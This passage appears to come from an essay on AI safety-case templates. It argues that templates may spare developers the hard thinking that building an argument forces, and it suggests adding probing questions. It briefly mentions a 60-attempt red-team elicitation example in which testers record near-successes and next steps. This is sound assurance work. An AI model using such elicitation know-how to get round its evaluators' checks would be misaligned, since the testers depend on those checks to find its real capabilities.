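Templates save work, but a developer who receives a finished structure may never have to think as hard as Clymer, who learned about rare faults by trying to construct an argument. Habli and colleagues similarly suggest that automation could remove the manual work that makes engineers understand their own system. A template could recover some of that understanding by including questions like QNX's as well as blanks for evidence. In the 60-attempt example, the testers would have to record whether any attempt came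 close to succeeding and what they would try next if they were paid to make the model succeed.
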